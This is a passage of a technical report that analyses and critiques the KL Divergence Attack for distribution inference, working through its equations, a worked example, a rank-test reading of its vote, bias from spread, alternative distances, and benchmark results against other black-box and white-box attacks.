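Suri and colleagues call λ a "weighted vote". It is unrelated to the cut-off λ in the Threshold Test. Its sign indicates which of the two shadow models the victim resembles more, and its size indicates by how much. A positive λ means the first divergence is larger, so the victim's predictions are further from those of the G₀ model and the vote goes to G₁. A negative λ is a vote for G₀.

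The third equation adds up the votes of all pairs and turns the total into a guess:

b̂ = 1 if Σᵢ Σⱼ λ(M, M₀ⁱ, M₁ʲ) > 0, and b̂ = 0 otherwise  (3)

The index i runs over the shadow models from G₀(D) and j over those from G₁(D), so the adversary pairs every model of one family with every model of the other. With 50 models in each family, there are 2,500 pairs. As before, b̂ = 1 means the adversary guesses G₁(D).

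The adversary does not have to fit anything here. ZTO requires fitting a meta-classifier and the Threshold Test requires fitting a cut-off, but the cut-off in Equation 3 is zero for every data set.

### What the researchers ran

The attack that Suri and colleagues tested differs from Equation 3 in three ways:

- It uses a random 80% of the pairs, which is 2,000 out of 2,500. The researchers tried several other fractions, with comparable results.
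- It normalises the differences from Equation 2, which means putting them on a common scale.
- It aggregates them by voting, where Equation 3 adds them up.

The first change matters least. It saves little computation, although they justify it by saying that using all pairs can require a lot. The adversary computes only one average divergence per shadow model, 100 in all, and then does one subtraction per pair.

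Voting changes the method more. In Equation 3, pairs with larger differences count for more. With voting, each pair counts equally and only the sign of its difference matters, which can change the answer. The published accuracy figures are for the version with voting. The researchers also tried the attack without voting, and with the two models in the KL divergence swapped. They write that the version they kept performed best, but give no figures for the others.

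The paper says only that the attack normalises the differences "across all differences observed for local models", which could mean several things. Dividing them all by the same positive number, such as the largest difference, would not change any signs, so it would not affect a count of signs. Subtracting an average could change signs. If that average came from the victim's own pairs, the normalised differences would always add up to zero, which would remove the information that Equation 3 uses. If it came from treating shadow models as victims, it would adjust the cut-off to those models, which could be useful when the attack is biased towards one candidate. The paper also does not specify whether every vote counts equally.

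Equation 3 therefore describes the idea behind the attack but not the exact procedure that produced the published results. Suri and colleagues released their code, which is a better starting point for reproducing the figures. Its "rebase" package trains the models and runs the attacks. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a Python library for testing how a defence against one risk affects others. The library includes the attack from Suri and colleagues as its only distribution inference attack. The paper reports baseline results for the library's other attacks but not for this one, so it does not provide an independent check.

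The researchers had to adapt the method for label-only access. A bare label amounts to a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and Equation 1 would then require dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero, so they replaced the 0s and 1s with 0.01 and 0.99. In a two-class task, if the adversary converts the shadow models' outputs in the same way, each probe contributes nothing when the two labels agree and about 4.5 when they differ. Equation 1 then measures how often the two models disagree.

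A second label-only version uses extra queries to recover some of the missing detail. For each probe, the adversary generates 10 similar inputs by adding a little random noise to every feature, submits them and averages the labels. If seven of the 10 are labeled class 1, the adversary uses 0.7 as the victim's probability for that class.

### A worked example

The following invented example has two classes, two probes and two shadow models per candidate. The second and third columns give each model's probability for class 1. The remaining columns give each model's divergence from the victim.

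| Model | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | KL on probe 1 | KL on probe 2 | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim M | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | |
| M₀¹ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.0226 | 0.0226 | 0.0226 |
| M₀² | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.0498 | 0.0058 | 0.0278 |
| M₁¹ | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| M₁² | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.0611 | 0 | 0.0305 |

The first G₁ model's predictions are almost identical to the victim's. The second G₁ model matches the victim exactly on one probe but is far off on the other, and its average divergence is the largest of the four. Both G₀ models have average divergences between those of the two G₁ models.

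Equation 2 gives a difference for each of the four pairs:

| Pair | λ | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| M₀¹ and M₁¹ | 0.0226 − 0.0010 = +0.0216 | G₁ |
| M₀¹ and M₁² | 0.0226 − 0.0305 = −0.0079 | G₀ |
| M₀² and M₁¹ | 0.0278 − 0.0010 = +0.0268 | G₁ |
| M₀² and M₁² | 0.0278 − 0.0305 = −0.0027 | G₀ |

The total is about +0.038. It is positive, so by Equation 3 the adversary answers "1" and names G₁(D).

Counting the signs of the four differences gives a tie, with two votes for each candidate. The count doesn't include the margins, which are wider for the G₁ votes than for the G₀ votes. Dividing the differences by the largest gives 0.81, −0.30, 1.00 and −0.10, but the count is still tied.

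Random sampling would break the tie arbitrarily. Suppose the adversary uses three of the four pairs, which is as close to 80% as possible. If the omitted pair is one of the two that favour G₁, G₀ wins the vote 2–1. Otherwise, G₁ wins 2–1. The sum stays positive whichever pair is omitted.

With 2,000 pairs, an exact tie is very unlikely, and leaving out a few pairs hardly matters. But the pairs are not independent, because they share models. In the example, M₁¹ wins both of its comparisons and M₁² loses both, so the vote depends entirely on the two G₁ models. In the full attack, each shadow model belongs to 50 pairs, so one unusual model can affect up to 50 votes.

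All five models in the example predict the same labels, so the Threshold Test could not tell them apart. The label-only attack could not either if the adversary used only the two original probes and reduced every output to a label. All the divergences would then be zero, and the adversary would answer "0" by default under Equation 3.

### Queries and training runs

The adversary submits each probe to the victim once and reuses the answers for every pair of shadow models. An attack with 1,000 probes therefore takes 1,000 queries, the most that ZTO used. The choice of probes doesn't depend on the victim's answers, so the adversary can send them all in one batch. The label-only version with 10 noisy copies of each probe would take 10,000 queries. The adversary also computes 100,000 predictions with the 100 shadow models, but does this locally.

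Training the shadow models is the most computationally demanding step. One attack on one pair of candidates takes 100 training runs, compared with 1,600 for the white-box attack in the same experiments, which used 750 models per candidate to train its meta-classifier and 50 to validate it. The adversary can reuse the shadow models against any other victim with the same task, architecture and candidates. Adding another candidate ratio takes 50 more runs. An adversary with less computing power can use fewer shadow models, but the attack will be somewhat less accurate.

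Evaluating the attack requires training far more models than carrying it out, because the researchers also need many victim models whose training distribution they know. Suri and colleagues usually trained 250 victims per distribution, and 100 for the largest networks. They repeated each experiment five times, with 50 shadow models per distribution each time. For a property such as the share of women, they compared a ratio of 0.5 with ten alternatives, for eleven distributions in total. If they reused the models trained at 0.5 for all ten comparisons, they needed 2,750 victims and 2,750 shadow models, or 5,500 training runs for one property of one data set.

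## What the pairwise sum computes, and other distances between predictions

Equation 3 sums 2,500 differences, all computed from the same 100 numbers, one average divergence per shadow model. Rearranging the sum shows that the pairing does not affect the result. The derivations in this section are original to this report except where a source is cited.

### From 2,500 pairs to two averages

Write aᵢ for the average divergence of the i-th G₀ model from the victim and bⱼ for that of the j-th G₁ model. Each pair contributes aᵢ − bⱼ. With n shadow models per candidate, every aᵢ and every bⱼ appears in n pairs, so

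Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − bⱼ) = n · Σᵢ aᵢ − n · Σⱼ bⱼ = n² · (ā − b̄)

where ā and b̄ are the averages over the two families. The factor n² is positive and can't change the sign. The adversary therefore answers "1" exactly when the G₀ models are, on average, further from the victim than the G₁ models. In the worked example, ā is 0.0252 and b̄ is 0.0157. The difference is 0.0094, and multiplying it by the four pairs gives the total of 0.038 found earlier.

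Using a random 80% of the pairs hardly changes this. Each shadow model then appears in about 40 pairs, give or take three, so the sum compares two averages with slightly uneven weights, which add a little noise but no information.

An adversary could get the same answer as Equation 3 without forming any pairs, so the use of pairs can't explain the attack's superiority in that case. Suri and colleagues credit pairs because their number grows with the square of the number of models, and they write that earlier attacks used "information from models in isolation". Their experiments don't support this explanation well either. With five shadow models per candidate there are only 25 pairs, yet the attack averaged 73.0% accuracy on the share of women in the census data, compared with 61.3% for the Threshold Test with 50 models per candidate. Accuracy rose when the researchers used more shadow models,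 but that would happen with any method that compares two averages.

A better explanation comes from writing out the logarithm in Equation 1. Let N̄₀(x)_c be the average probability that the G₀ models give to class c on probe x, and N̄₁(x)_c the same for the G₁ models. Let H̄₀ and H̄₁ be the average entropies of the two families' predictions. (The entropy of a prediction vector p is −Σ p_c · log p_c, which is largest when all classes are equally likely.) Then

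ā − b̄ = (H̄₁ − H̄₀) + average over x of Σ_c [N̄₁(x)_c − N̄₀(x)_c] · log M(x)_c

Before querying the victim, the adversary can compute everything here except log M(x)_c, so Equation 3 is a linear classifier. It multiplies each of the victim's log-probabilities by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and checks the sign. In the worked example, the constant is −0.1155 and the weighted sum is 0.1250, so the total is again 0.0094.

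ZTO with logistic regression is also a linear classifier on the victim's outputs, and differs mainly in how it sets the weights. It fits thousands of weights jointly to about a hundred examples, while Equation 3 sets each weight separately, as the difference between two averages of 50 predictions. With so few examples, the added flexibility of joint fitting can improve the attack only a little, and can make it much worse by fitting noise.

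Statisticians have studied the same situation in genetics, where a data set may have thousands of measurements per patient and only a dozen patients. Hall and Pham (2010), in *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data*, analysed classifiers that compare a new observation with the average of each class. They proved that a version of this method, corrected for differences in spread, is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor, when the classes differ mainly in their averages. Methods that estimate the whole distribution of each class do badly under these conditions. However, support vector machines, which fit their weights jointly, reached the same optimum under somewhat stricter assumptions. Joint fitting therefore does not necessarily make a classifier perform badly, and ZTO might do better with a different meta-classifier, though nobody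 appears to have tested this on shadow models.

### Voting is a rank test

Pairs matter when the adversary counts signs, as in the version of the attack that Suri and colleagues ran. If every vote counts equally and the unexplained normalisation step changes no signs, the number of votes for G₁ is the number of pairs in which aᵢ is larger than bⱼ. This count is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Dividing it by the number of pairs estimates the probability that a randomly chosen G₀ model is further from the victim than a randomly chosen G₁ model. The adversary answers "1" if this estimate is more than one half.

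U depends only on how the divergences rank. In the worked example, the order from nearest to furthest is M₁¹, M₀¹, M₀², M₁². The G₀ models have ranks 2 and 3, which add to 5. The smallest total possible for two models is 1 + 2 = 3, so U = 5 − 3 = 2 out of 4 pairs, the tie found earlier.

Ranking limits the damage from a single bad shadow model. Suppose that 99 shadow models have divergences between 0.02 and 0.03 and the last one, a G₀ model whose training went wrong, has a divergence of 5. That model raises ā by about 0.1, enough to make the sum positive wherever the others fall in that range, but it affects only 50 of the 2,500 pairs in the vote. If the divergences follow a normal distribution, a rank comparison needs only about 5% more models than a comparison of averages to be equally reliable, and with extreme values it can need far fewer. Suri and colleagues don't explain why voting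 worked better for them, but it may be because KL divergence has no upper limit and so can produce extreme values.

Voting doesn't rescue the argument from the number of pairs, though. Suppose that the two families are equally far from the victim, so that each vote is a toss-up. If the 2,500 votes were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of 25. But each model takes part in 50 pairs, and the standard formula for U gives

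√(50 · 50 · 101 / 12) ≈ 145

A result of 1,400 votes to 1,100 is only one standard deviation from a tie. It would be six if the votes were independent. The 2,500 votes are about as reliable as 74 independent ones, which is fewer than the number of shadow models. With n models per candidate, the equivalent number of independent votes is about 1.5n, so it grows in proportion to n, not n².

### A noisier family looks further away

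A cut-off of zero treats the two candidates equally only if their shadow models are equally consistent. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, use a formula that splits an average divergence into separate parts. If the victim M is fixed and N ranges over one family of shadow models with average prediction N̄, the formula becomes

average of KL(N‖M) = KL(N̄‖M) + average of KL(N‖N̄)

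The first term on the right is how far the family's average prediction is from the victim's. The second is the family's spread, the average divergence of its members from that average prediction. The spread doesn't depend on the victim, but it adds to the family's apparent distance. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on more efficient ways to evaluate models, uses the same quantity to measure how much a group of models disagree.

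This happens in the worked example. The average prediction of the G₁ models is 0.0093 from the victim's and that of the G₀ models is 0.0239, a gap of 0.0146 in favour of G₁. But the G₁ predictions are more spread out, with a spread of 0.0065 against 0.0013 for G₀. Subtracting the difference in spread, 0.0052, shrinks the gap by more than a third, to 0.0094.

For small differences the effect has a simple form. If a shadow model gives class 1 a probability p close to the victim's q in a two-class task, the divergence is roughly

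(p − q)² / (2q(1 − q))

The numerator, averaged over a family, is the squared distance between the family's average prediction and the victim's, plus the variance of the shadow models' predictions. A family with enough variance will therefore look further away than a less varied one, even from its own members.

Suppose, for example, that on every probe the G₀ models give class 1 a probability of 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the G₁ models give 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Victims vary in the same way as shadow models. The average squared distances are:

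| Victim trained on | Distance from G₀ models | Distance from G₁ models | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₀(D) | 0.0008 | 0.0038 | 0 |
| G₁(D) | 0.0038 | 0.0050 | 0 |

If the models' deviations on different probes are independent, averaging over many probes brings every victim's distances close to these figures. The adversary then always answers "0" and is right half the time, even though the two families clearly differ. Voting does not help, because nearly every G₁ model is further from the victim than nearly every G₀ model.

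This is a known flaw of the average distance classifier, which is Equation 3 with squared distance in place of KL divergence. Roy, Sarkar and Dutta (2020), in *On a Generalization of the Average Distance Classifier*, explain that when there are very many dimensions, the classifier works only if the squared distance between the two classes' averages exceeds the difference between their variances. Otherwise it assigns everything to the less variable class. In the example, the squared distance is 0.03² = 0.0009, which is less than the 0.0021 difference between the variances.

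The families may also differ only in their spread. In the regression example from the theory section, both candidates gave the correct slope on average, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.1 under G₀(D) and 0.05 under G₁(D). Suppose an adversary compares slopes by squared distance. If the victim's slope is off by e, its average squared distance is e² + 0.01 from the G₀ models and e² + 0.0025 from the G₁ models. The difference is 0.0075 for every victim, so the adversary always answers "1" and is right 50% of the time, while the best possible test on the same slopes is right about 66% of the time. KL divergence has the same problem whenever the two families have identical average predictions, because they then differ only in spread. Equation 3 can therefore miss part of the leak that Hartmann and colleagues traced to finite training data.

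How much this bias matters on real data is unknown. The attack is highly accurate on many data sets, so the bias can't be large there compared with the distance between the families. It may matter more where the attack did badly, or where the two property ratios are close. A biased attack makes most of its mistakes in one direction, which would be easy to detect, but Suri and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

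### Correcting the cut-off

The simplest correction is for the adversary to average each family's predictions on every probe, then check whether KL(N̄₀‖M) is larger than KL(N̄₁‖M). This removes the spread term and needs no further training or queries. Long, Bindschaedler and Gunter (2017) had already used this type of comparison for membership inference in *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy*, averaging the predictions of shadow models trained with the target record separately from those of shadow models trained without it.

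A small bias remains because an average of 50 models is still slightly noisy. Hall and Pham show that, for squared distance, averaging divides each family's variance by its number of training examples, which here are the 50 models. In the invented case above, the bias falls from 0.0021 to 0.00004, far below the squared distance of 0.0009 between the families. The adversary can also estimate the remaining bias and subtract it.

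A more general correction is to choose the cut-off using held-out shadow models, much as the Threshold Test does. The adversary treats each of the 100 shadow models in turn as the victim, computes ā − b̄ from the other 99, and picks the cut-off that best separates the two families. In the invented case, G₀ victims score −0.0030 and G₁ victims −0.0012, so any cut-off between those values would work, but zero would not. This method also corrects for biases that the approximation leaves out, and it works with voting, where the adversary would adjust the number of votes needed to win.

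Calibration, like the Threshold Test, makes the attack depend on the victim behaving like a shadow model, which it may not do if it has a different architecture or more training data. The risk should be smaller than with the Threshold Test, because extra random variation in the victim adds about the same amount to ā and b̄ and mostly cancels out. An adversary could also run the attack with and without calibration and treat a disagreement as a sign that the answer is unreliable.

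### Four ways to measure the distance

Suri and colleagues mention Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation distance as possible replacements for KL divergence. They report no scores for either.

For two prediction vectors p and q, let KL(p‖q) be the divergence from Equation 1 on a single probe, and let m = (p + q)/2 be their midpoint. The other two measures are

JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p‖m) + ½ · KL(q‖m)

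TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ_c |p_c − q_c|

With two classes, total variation is just the difference between the two probabilities for class 1. The measures differ in their range and in how they treat probabilities of zero:

| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Effect of a zero probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(shadow‖victim), used in the attack | 0 to infinity | No | Infinite if the victim gives zero to a class that the shadow model considers possible |
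| KL(victim‖shadow) | 0 to infinity | No | Infinite if the shadow model gives zero to a class that the victim considers possible |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0 to log 2 (0.693) | Yes | Always finite |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Yes | Always finite |

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), means that predictions with a small KL divergence must also have a small total variation distance. *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that its constant is the best possible. However, two predictions can be very close in total variation and still have an enormous KL divergence. Jensen–Shannon divergence is never more than log 2 times the total variation distance, according to *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020), so it must be small whenever the total variation distance is small.

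In practice, the measures differ in how much weight they give to small probabilities. For the surfboard model, the correct prediction for July was 5.2% with mostly northern customers and 2.8% with mostly southern ones. The total variation distance between these predictions is 0.024, the same as between 50% and 52.4%. But KL(2.8%‖5.2%) is 0.0070, about six times the KL divergence between 50% and 52.4%. This extra weight makes sense if small probabilities are more precise, as they are when estimated by counting cases in a sample. A difference of 2.4 percentage points is then stronger evidence near zero than near 50%.

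The same weighting does harm when small probabilities are unreliable, as they often are because neural networks tend to be overconfident. If a shadow model gives a class a probability of 1.01% and the victim gives it 0.01%, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.037. Probabilities of 50% and 51% have the same total variation distance, but their KL divergence is about 180 times smaller, so a few probes of the first kind can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

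Reversing the order of the models probably makes this worse. In the published attack, only the victim's probabilities appear in the denominator. In the reversed version, a near-zero probability from any of the 100 shadow models can produce a huge divergence. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, the reversed version compares the victim with an average of the shadow models' log-probabilities, converted back to probabilities, so one overconfident model can pull the average close to zero. For example, if two shadow models give a class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, their ordinary average is about 0.25, but the average through logarithms is about 0.01. This could explain why the reversed version did worse when Suri and colleagues tried it.

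### The worked example again

The table gives each shadow model's average distance from the victim under all four measures, for the same two probes as before.

| Model | KL(shadow‖victim) | KL(victim‖shadow) | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀¹ | 0.0226 | 0.0216 | 0.0055 | 0.100 |
| M₀² | 0.0278 | 0.0264 | 0.0067 | 0.100 |
| M₁¹ | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.020 |
| M₁² | 0.0305 | 0.0360 | 0.0082 | 0.075 |
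| Votes for G₁ | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The sum favours G₁ under every measure. The vote is tied under three of them, but under total variation G₁ wins all four pairs. Only M₁² changes position. It is the furthest from the victim under those three measures and the second closest under total variation.

M₁² matches the victim exactly on one probe and is off by 0.15 on the other, while M₀¹ is off by 0.10 on both. Total variation adds these errors, so M₁² is closer, with 0.15 against 0.20. The other measures behave roughly like squares for small differences, so they penalise M₁²'s single error (0.15² = 0.0225) more than M₀¹'s two smaller ones (2 × 0.10² = 0.02).

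M₁² also loses to M₀², but squaring does not explain this, because M₁² is at least as close to the victim on both probes. On the first probe, the victim predicts 0.70, M₀² predicts 0.55 and M₁² predicts 0.85. Both are off by 0.15, but M₁² is nearer to 1, where KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence give differences more weight. Its divergence on that probe is 0.0611, compared with 0.0498 for M₀². This gap outweighs M₁²'s advantage on the second probe, where it matches the victim exactly and M₀² is off by 0.05.

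An invented example can't show that total variation is the better choice. If models trained on G₁(D) really were more variable on some probes, an occasional large error would be weak evidence, and total variation would be better because it gives such errors less weight. If large errors were rare and informative, KL divergence would be better. Total variation is also still biased against the noisier family. In the earlier case with averages of 0.60 and 0.63, and with normally distributed predictions, a victim from G₁(D) is on average 0.049 from the G₀ models and 0.056 from the G₁ models, so the adversary would still name G₀.

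Total variation may have an advantage if the adversary also corrects for spread. Roy and colleagues make this correction by subtracting from each average distance half the average distance between members of the same class. With squared distance, the corrected classifier can detect only differences between the class averages, but with certain other distances, including the unsquared one, it can also detect differences in spread. For a two-class model, total variation on each probe is such an unsquared distance.

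In one of their simulations, the two classes had the same averages and the same total variance but varied in different dimensions. With 50 training examples per class and 1,000 dimensions, the classifiers based on squared distance were wrong 50% of the time and the modified one was never wrong. An attack built like the modified classifier might pick up the finite-data leak that Equation 3 misses. But the gain would probably be smaller than in the simulation, because the theory assumes that most dimensions are nearly independent, and one model's predictions on different probes are closely related.

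### With labels only, the distances are equivalent

The choice of distance doesn't matter if the adversary reduces both the victim's and the shadow models' outputs to labels. The total variation distance between two labels is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ, so its average over the probes is the disagreement rate, the share of probes on which the two models predict different classes. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 times this rate.

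For KL divergence, the label-only attack uses ε = 0.01 in place of 0 and 1 − ε in place of 1. Each disagreement then contributes

(1 − 2ε) · log((1 − ε)/ε) = 0.98 · log 99 ≈ 4.50

so the clipped KL divergence is 4.50 times the disagreement rate. Multiplying every distance by the same positive number changes neither the sign of the sum nor any vote, so all three measures always give the same answer. The value of ε makes no difference either, as long as it is below one half. The result also holds for more than two classes, because every disagreement still contributes the same amount.

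This changes if the adversary clips only the victim's labels and keeps the shadow models' full probabilities. Suri and colleagues don't specify which they did. In a two-class task, if y(x) is the victim's label for probe x, the difference between the families becomes

ā − b̄ = (H̄₁ − H̄₀) + log((1 − ε)/ε) · average over x of [N̄₁(x)_y(x) − N̄₀(x)_y(x)]

Now ε matters, because a smaller ε gives the second term more weight relative to the first. The adversary keeps more detail from the shadow models but also introduces a new bias. A label is equivalent to a completely confident prediction, so it tends to be closer to whichever family is more confident. In the worked example, the victim's labels are class 1 and class 0, and the formula gives +0.56, which clearly favors G₁. But any victim with those two labels would get the same result, including the two G₀ shadow models. The adversary could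 detect this problem by reducing the outputs of held-out shadow models to labels and then treating those models as victims.

The version with 10 noisy copies of each probe falls between these cases. It produces probabilities such as 0.7, so the distances differ again, and ε matters only when all 10 labels agree.

### No published comparison

No later paper appears to have compared these distances for distribution inference. Work on shadow models has since mostly changed other parts of the attack. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) looks for more efficient ways to train the shadow models. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) returns to a meta-classifier trained on concatenated outputs, as in ZTO. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes shadow-model attacks that learn to map statistics of a model's outputs to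 the property ratio, so they don't need a distance between predictions.

All the distances use the same prediction vectors, so anyone who has stored the predictions of the victims and shadow models from one experiment could compare the distances without training another model. They could also use the same data to test Equation 3 against voting, and a cut-off of zero against a calibrated one.

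## Experiments with a fully informed adversary

Suri and colleagues first tested the KL Divergence Attack under favourable conditions. The adversary knew both candidate distributions and the victim's architecture, had data from the same source as the victim's, and received full prediction vectors. They compared the attack with two other black-box attacks, the Threshold Test and ZTO, and with a white-box attack, PIN.

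### The benchmark

They chose twelve pairs of a task and a property from five data sets:

- Census19 is an updated and enlarged version of the US census data from earlier studies. The victim predicts income, and the adversary infers the share of women or of white people.
- Texas-100X contains hospital records. The victim predicts which of 20 surgical procedures a patient had, and the adversary infers the share of women, white people or Hispanic people.
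- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The victim detects smiles, sex or an open mouth, and the adversary infers the share of women, of young people, or of people with wavy hair or high cheekbones.
- RSNA Bone Age contains X-rays of children's hands. The victim predicts whether a child is older than 132 months, and the adversary infers the share of girls. In a second version, the researchers swapped the task and the property.
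- ogbn-arxiv is a citation network of computer science papers. The victim assigns each paper to one of 40 subject areas, and the adversary infers the average number of links per paper.

Most of the victim models were small. The census and hospital models had two layers, and the CelebA model had eight, not counting pooling layers. For the X-rays, the victim and the adversary both used a large pre-trained network, DenseNet, to turn each image into features, and trained only a two-layer network on those features.

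For the eleven pairs with a property ratio, the first candidate, α₀, was always 0.5, and the second, α₁, took ten values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, except 0.5. For the citation network, the researchers compared an average of 13 links with each whole number from 9 to 17 except 13. They took the median accuracy of five trials at each value and averaged these medians. This average includes both easy comparisons, in which one group is missing from the training data, and hard ones, such as 0.5 against 0.4. For the share of women in Census19, the mean accuracy was 82.5%, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points across the ten ratios.

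The victim and the adversary never shared training records. Sharing them can greatly raise an attack's accuracy, as an earlier experiment by Suri and Evans showed. Their victim models detected hijacked computers in graphs of network traffic. The adversary had to tell whether the training graphs had a low or a slightly higher clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other. A meta-classifier trained on just ten models was almost always right when both sides drew graphs from the same pool, but only about 51% accurate when their graphs were separate.

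### Accuracy of the four attacks

The table gives mean distinguishing accuracy in per cent, with mean n_leaked in brackets.

| Data set | Task / property | KL | Threshold Test | ZTO | PIN (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19 | Income / women | 82.5 (4.2) | 61.3 (0.9) | 54.4 (<0.1) | 81.0 (3.5) |
| Census19 | Income / white | 83.7 (3.3) | 59.4 (0.7) | 54.9 (<0.1) | 75.4 (1.1) |
| Texas-100X | Procedure / women | 82.5 (3.8) | 51.2 (<0.1) | 51.6 (<0.1) | 51.3 (<0.1) |
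| Texas-100X | Procedure / white | 81.6 (3.7) | 52.4 (<0.1) | 50.1 (<0.1) | 50.5 (<0.1) |
| Texas-100X | Procedure / Hispanic | 82.4 (3.8) | 50.0 (<0.1) | 50.0 (<0.1) | 50.1 (<0.1) |
| CelebA | Open mouth / wavy hair | 62.1 (<0.1) | 50.6 (<0.1) | 52.3 (<0.1) | 86.1 (2.4) |
| CelebA | Smile / women | 85.3 (3.2) | 55.4 (0.1) | 60.9 (0.2) | 68.4 (0.5) |
| CelebA | Sex / young | 86.3 (2.5) | 52.9 (<0.1) | 55.5 (0.1) | 81.2 (1.5) |
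| CelebA | Open mouth / high cheekbones | 76.7 (1.4) | 50.1 (<0.1) | 56.2 (0.1) | 88.6 (3.0) |
| RSNA Bone Age | Age / girls | 94.5 (12.1) | 64.0 (0.5) | 77.9 (1.6) | 95.2 (10.2) |
| RSNA Bone Age | Sex / age | 99.8 (22.6) | 68.5 (1.0) | 78.5 (3.3) | 75.2 (8.4) |
| ogbn-arxiv | Subject / links per paper | 92.6 (182.5) | 50.1 (<0.1) | 55.4 (6.2) | 71.9 (11.7) |

The KL Divergence Attack beat the better of the other two black-box attacks on every pair, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Its accuracy averaged 84.2% over all twelve pairs, compared with 58.1% for ZTO and 55.5% for the Threshold Test. The other attacks came close only on easy comparisons. For example, ZTO distinguished X-ray models trained on age ratios of 0.5 and 0.2 with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the KL attack, but it averaged 78.5% over all ratios on that pair.

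On all four pairs for which the researchers varied the number of shadow models, including the share of women in Census19, the KL attack did better with five per candidate than its black-box rivals did with 50. Using 400 per candidate raised its accuracy from 82.5% to 89.7% for the share of women in Census19 and from 85.3% to 89.2% for the share of women in CelebA, but by only one percentage point for the share of white people in Census19. The table therefore understates what an adversary with more computing power could achieve on some pairs.

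The KL attack's lead over ZTO may be overstated. Zhang and colleagues had reported accuracies of 61% to 98% for ZTO when the two ratios were 33:67 and 67:33. In the newer benchmark, with ratios of 0.5 and 0.2, which are almost as far apart, ZTO scored between 50% and 58% on every data set except the X-rays. The data sets differ, and some are probably harder. But the researchers who proposed the KL attack also ran the competing attacks, and a better-tuned ZTO might have narrowed the gap.

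Some of the n_leaked values are also less informative than they look. For the X-rays with ratios of 0.5 and 0.2, Suri and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.9% and an n_leaked of 20.1. By their formula, 99.9% corresponds to about 12. An n_leaked of 20.1 would require an accuracy of about 99.998%, which can't be measured with 250 victims per candidate, because one mistake among the 500 lowers the accuracy to 99.8%. Most likely, the attack made no mistakes, which would make n_leaked infinite, and the researchers substituted an accuracy just below 100%. The citation network result for 13 against 10 links implies the same substitution. The averages of 22.6 and 182.5 in the table therefore depend partly on an arbitrary cap.

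### The hospital records

Suri and colleagues call the "lack of virtually any inference risk" in Texas-100X surprising, but their table shows that the KL attack was about 82% accurate on all three properties of that data set, practically the same as on Census19. The description fits the other three attacks, none of which did much better than guessing there. Perhaps the researchers wrote it before they had the KL results. The table is more reliable, because the KL attack's accuracy is so similar across the properties and because the researchers later say in the same discussion that this attack finds meaningful leakage on every data set.

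This matters for two of their decisions. They used the supposed contrast between Census19 and Texas-100X to argue that risk varies unpredictably even among data sets of the same type. The KL results for these two data sets don't support that argument. They also left Texas-100X out of their tests of differential privacy because they considered Census19 the only tabular data set with nontrivial leakage.

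The number of classes may partly explain why the KL attack succeeded where its rivals found nothing. A hospital model returns 20 probabilities for each probe, so ZTO's meta-classifier has ten times as many weights to fit as it would for a two-class model, but no more shadow models to learn from.

### Why a black-box attack can beat a white-box one

The KL attack had higher mean accuracy than PIN on nine of the twelve pairs, although PIN had access to the victim's parameters and used 800 shadow models per candidate. PIN was clearly ahead on two pairs, both with victims that detect an open mouth, by 24 points on wavy hair and 12 points on high cheekbones. It also led by less than a point on the share of girls in the X-rays and trailed by 1.5 points on the share of women in Census19, but these two results are better read as ties.

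The average gap between PIN and the KL attack also depends heavily on one data set, Texas-100X. PIN averaged 72.9% over the twelve pairs, 11 points less than the KL attack. Without the three Texas-100X pairs, on which PIN did no better than guessing, PIN averages 80.3% and the KL attack 84.8%.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can run the model, so they can also carry out the KL attack. The best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as good as the best black-box one. PIN's worse results are evidence that PIN is a weak attack, not that parameters contain less information than predictions. Suri and colleagues agree, and attribute the results to the difficulty of learning from parameters. PIN has to find which patterns among a very large number of weights are related to the property, whereas the KL attack ignores the weights and compares predictions.

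Earlier results from Suri and Evans support this explanation. When they inferred the share of old people in CelebA, the meta-classifier reached an n_leaked of 0.12 with only the fully connected layers, but 0.07 with all the layers. Both values are low, but the extra layers would not have hurt an attack that could use them properly. For the share of women, using all the layers worked best. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023), which adapts these attacks so that an outsider can check a trainer's claims about its data, uses only the first layer's parameters, on the grounds that they capture such properties better than later layers. The CelebA results suggest that the most useful layers depend on the property.

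Suri and Evans also improved PIN by training it to estimate α using models from the whole range of ratios, instead of models from just two candidate distributions. To choose between two candidates, they took the one closer to the estimate. Accuracy on this choice rose by about 4 percentage points for the share of women in CelebA and by about 15 for the share of girls in the X-rays. The original version must have missed information that was already in the victims' parameters. Suri and colleagues did not include the improved version in their benchmark because it takes much more computation.

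On the citation network, PIN seems to have performed worse in the later study than in the earlier one. Suri and Evans reported an n_leaked of about 40 in most comparisons with a graph averaging 13 links per paper. In the later benchmark, PIN's average n_leaked was 11.7, and Suri and colleagues do not explain the drop. If PIN had performed as well as before, the KL attack's lead on this data set might have been much smaller.

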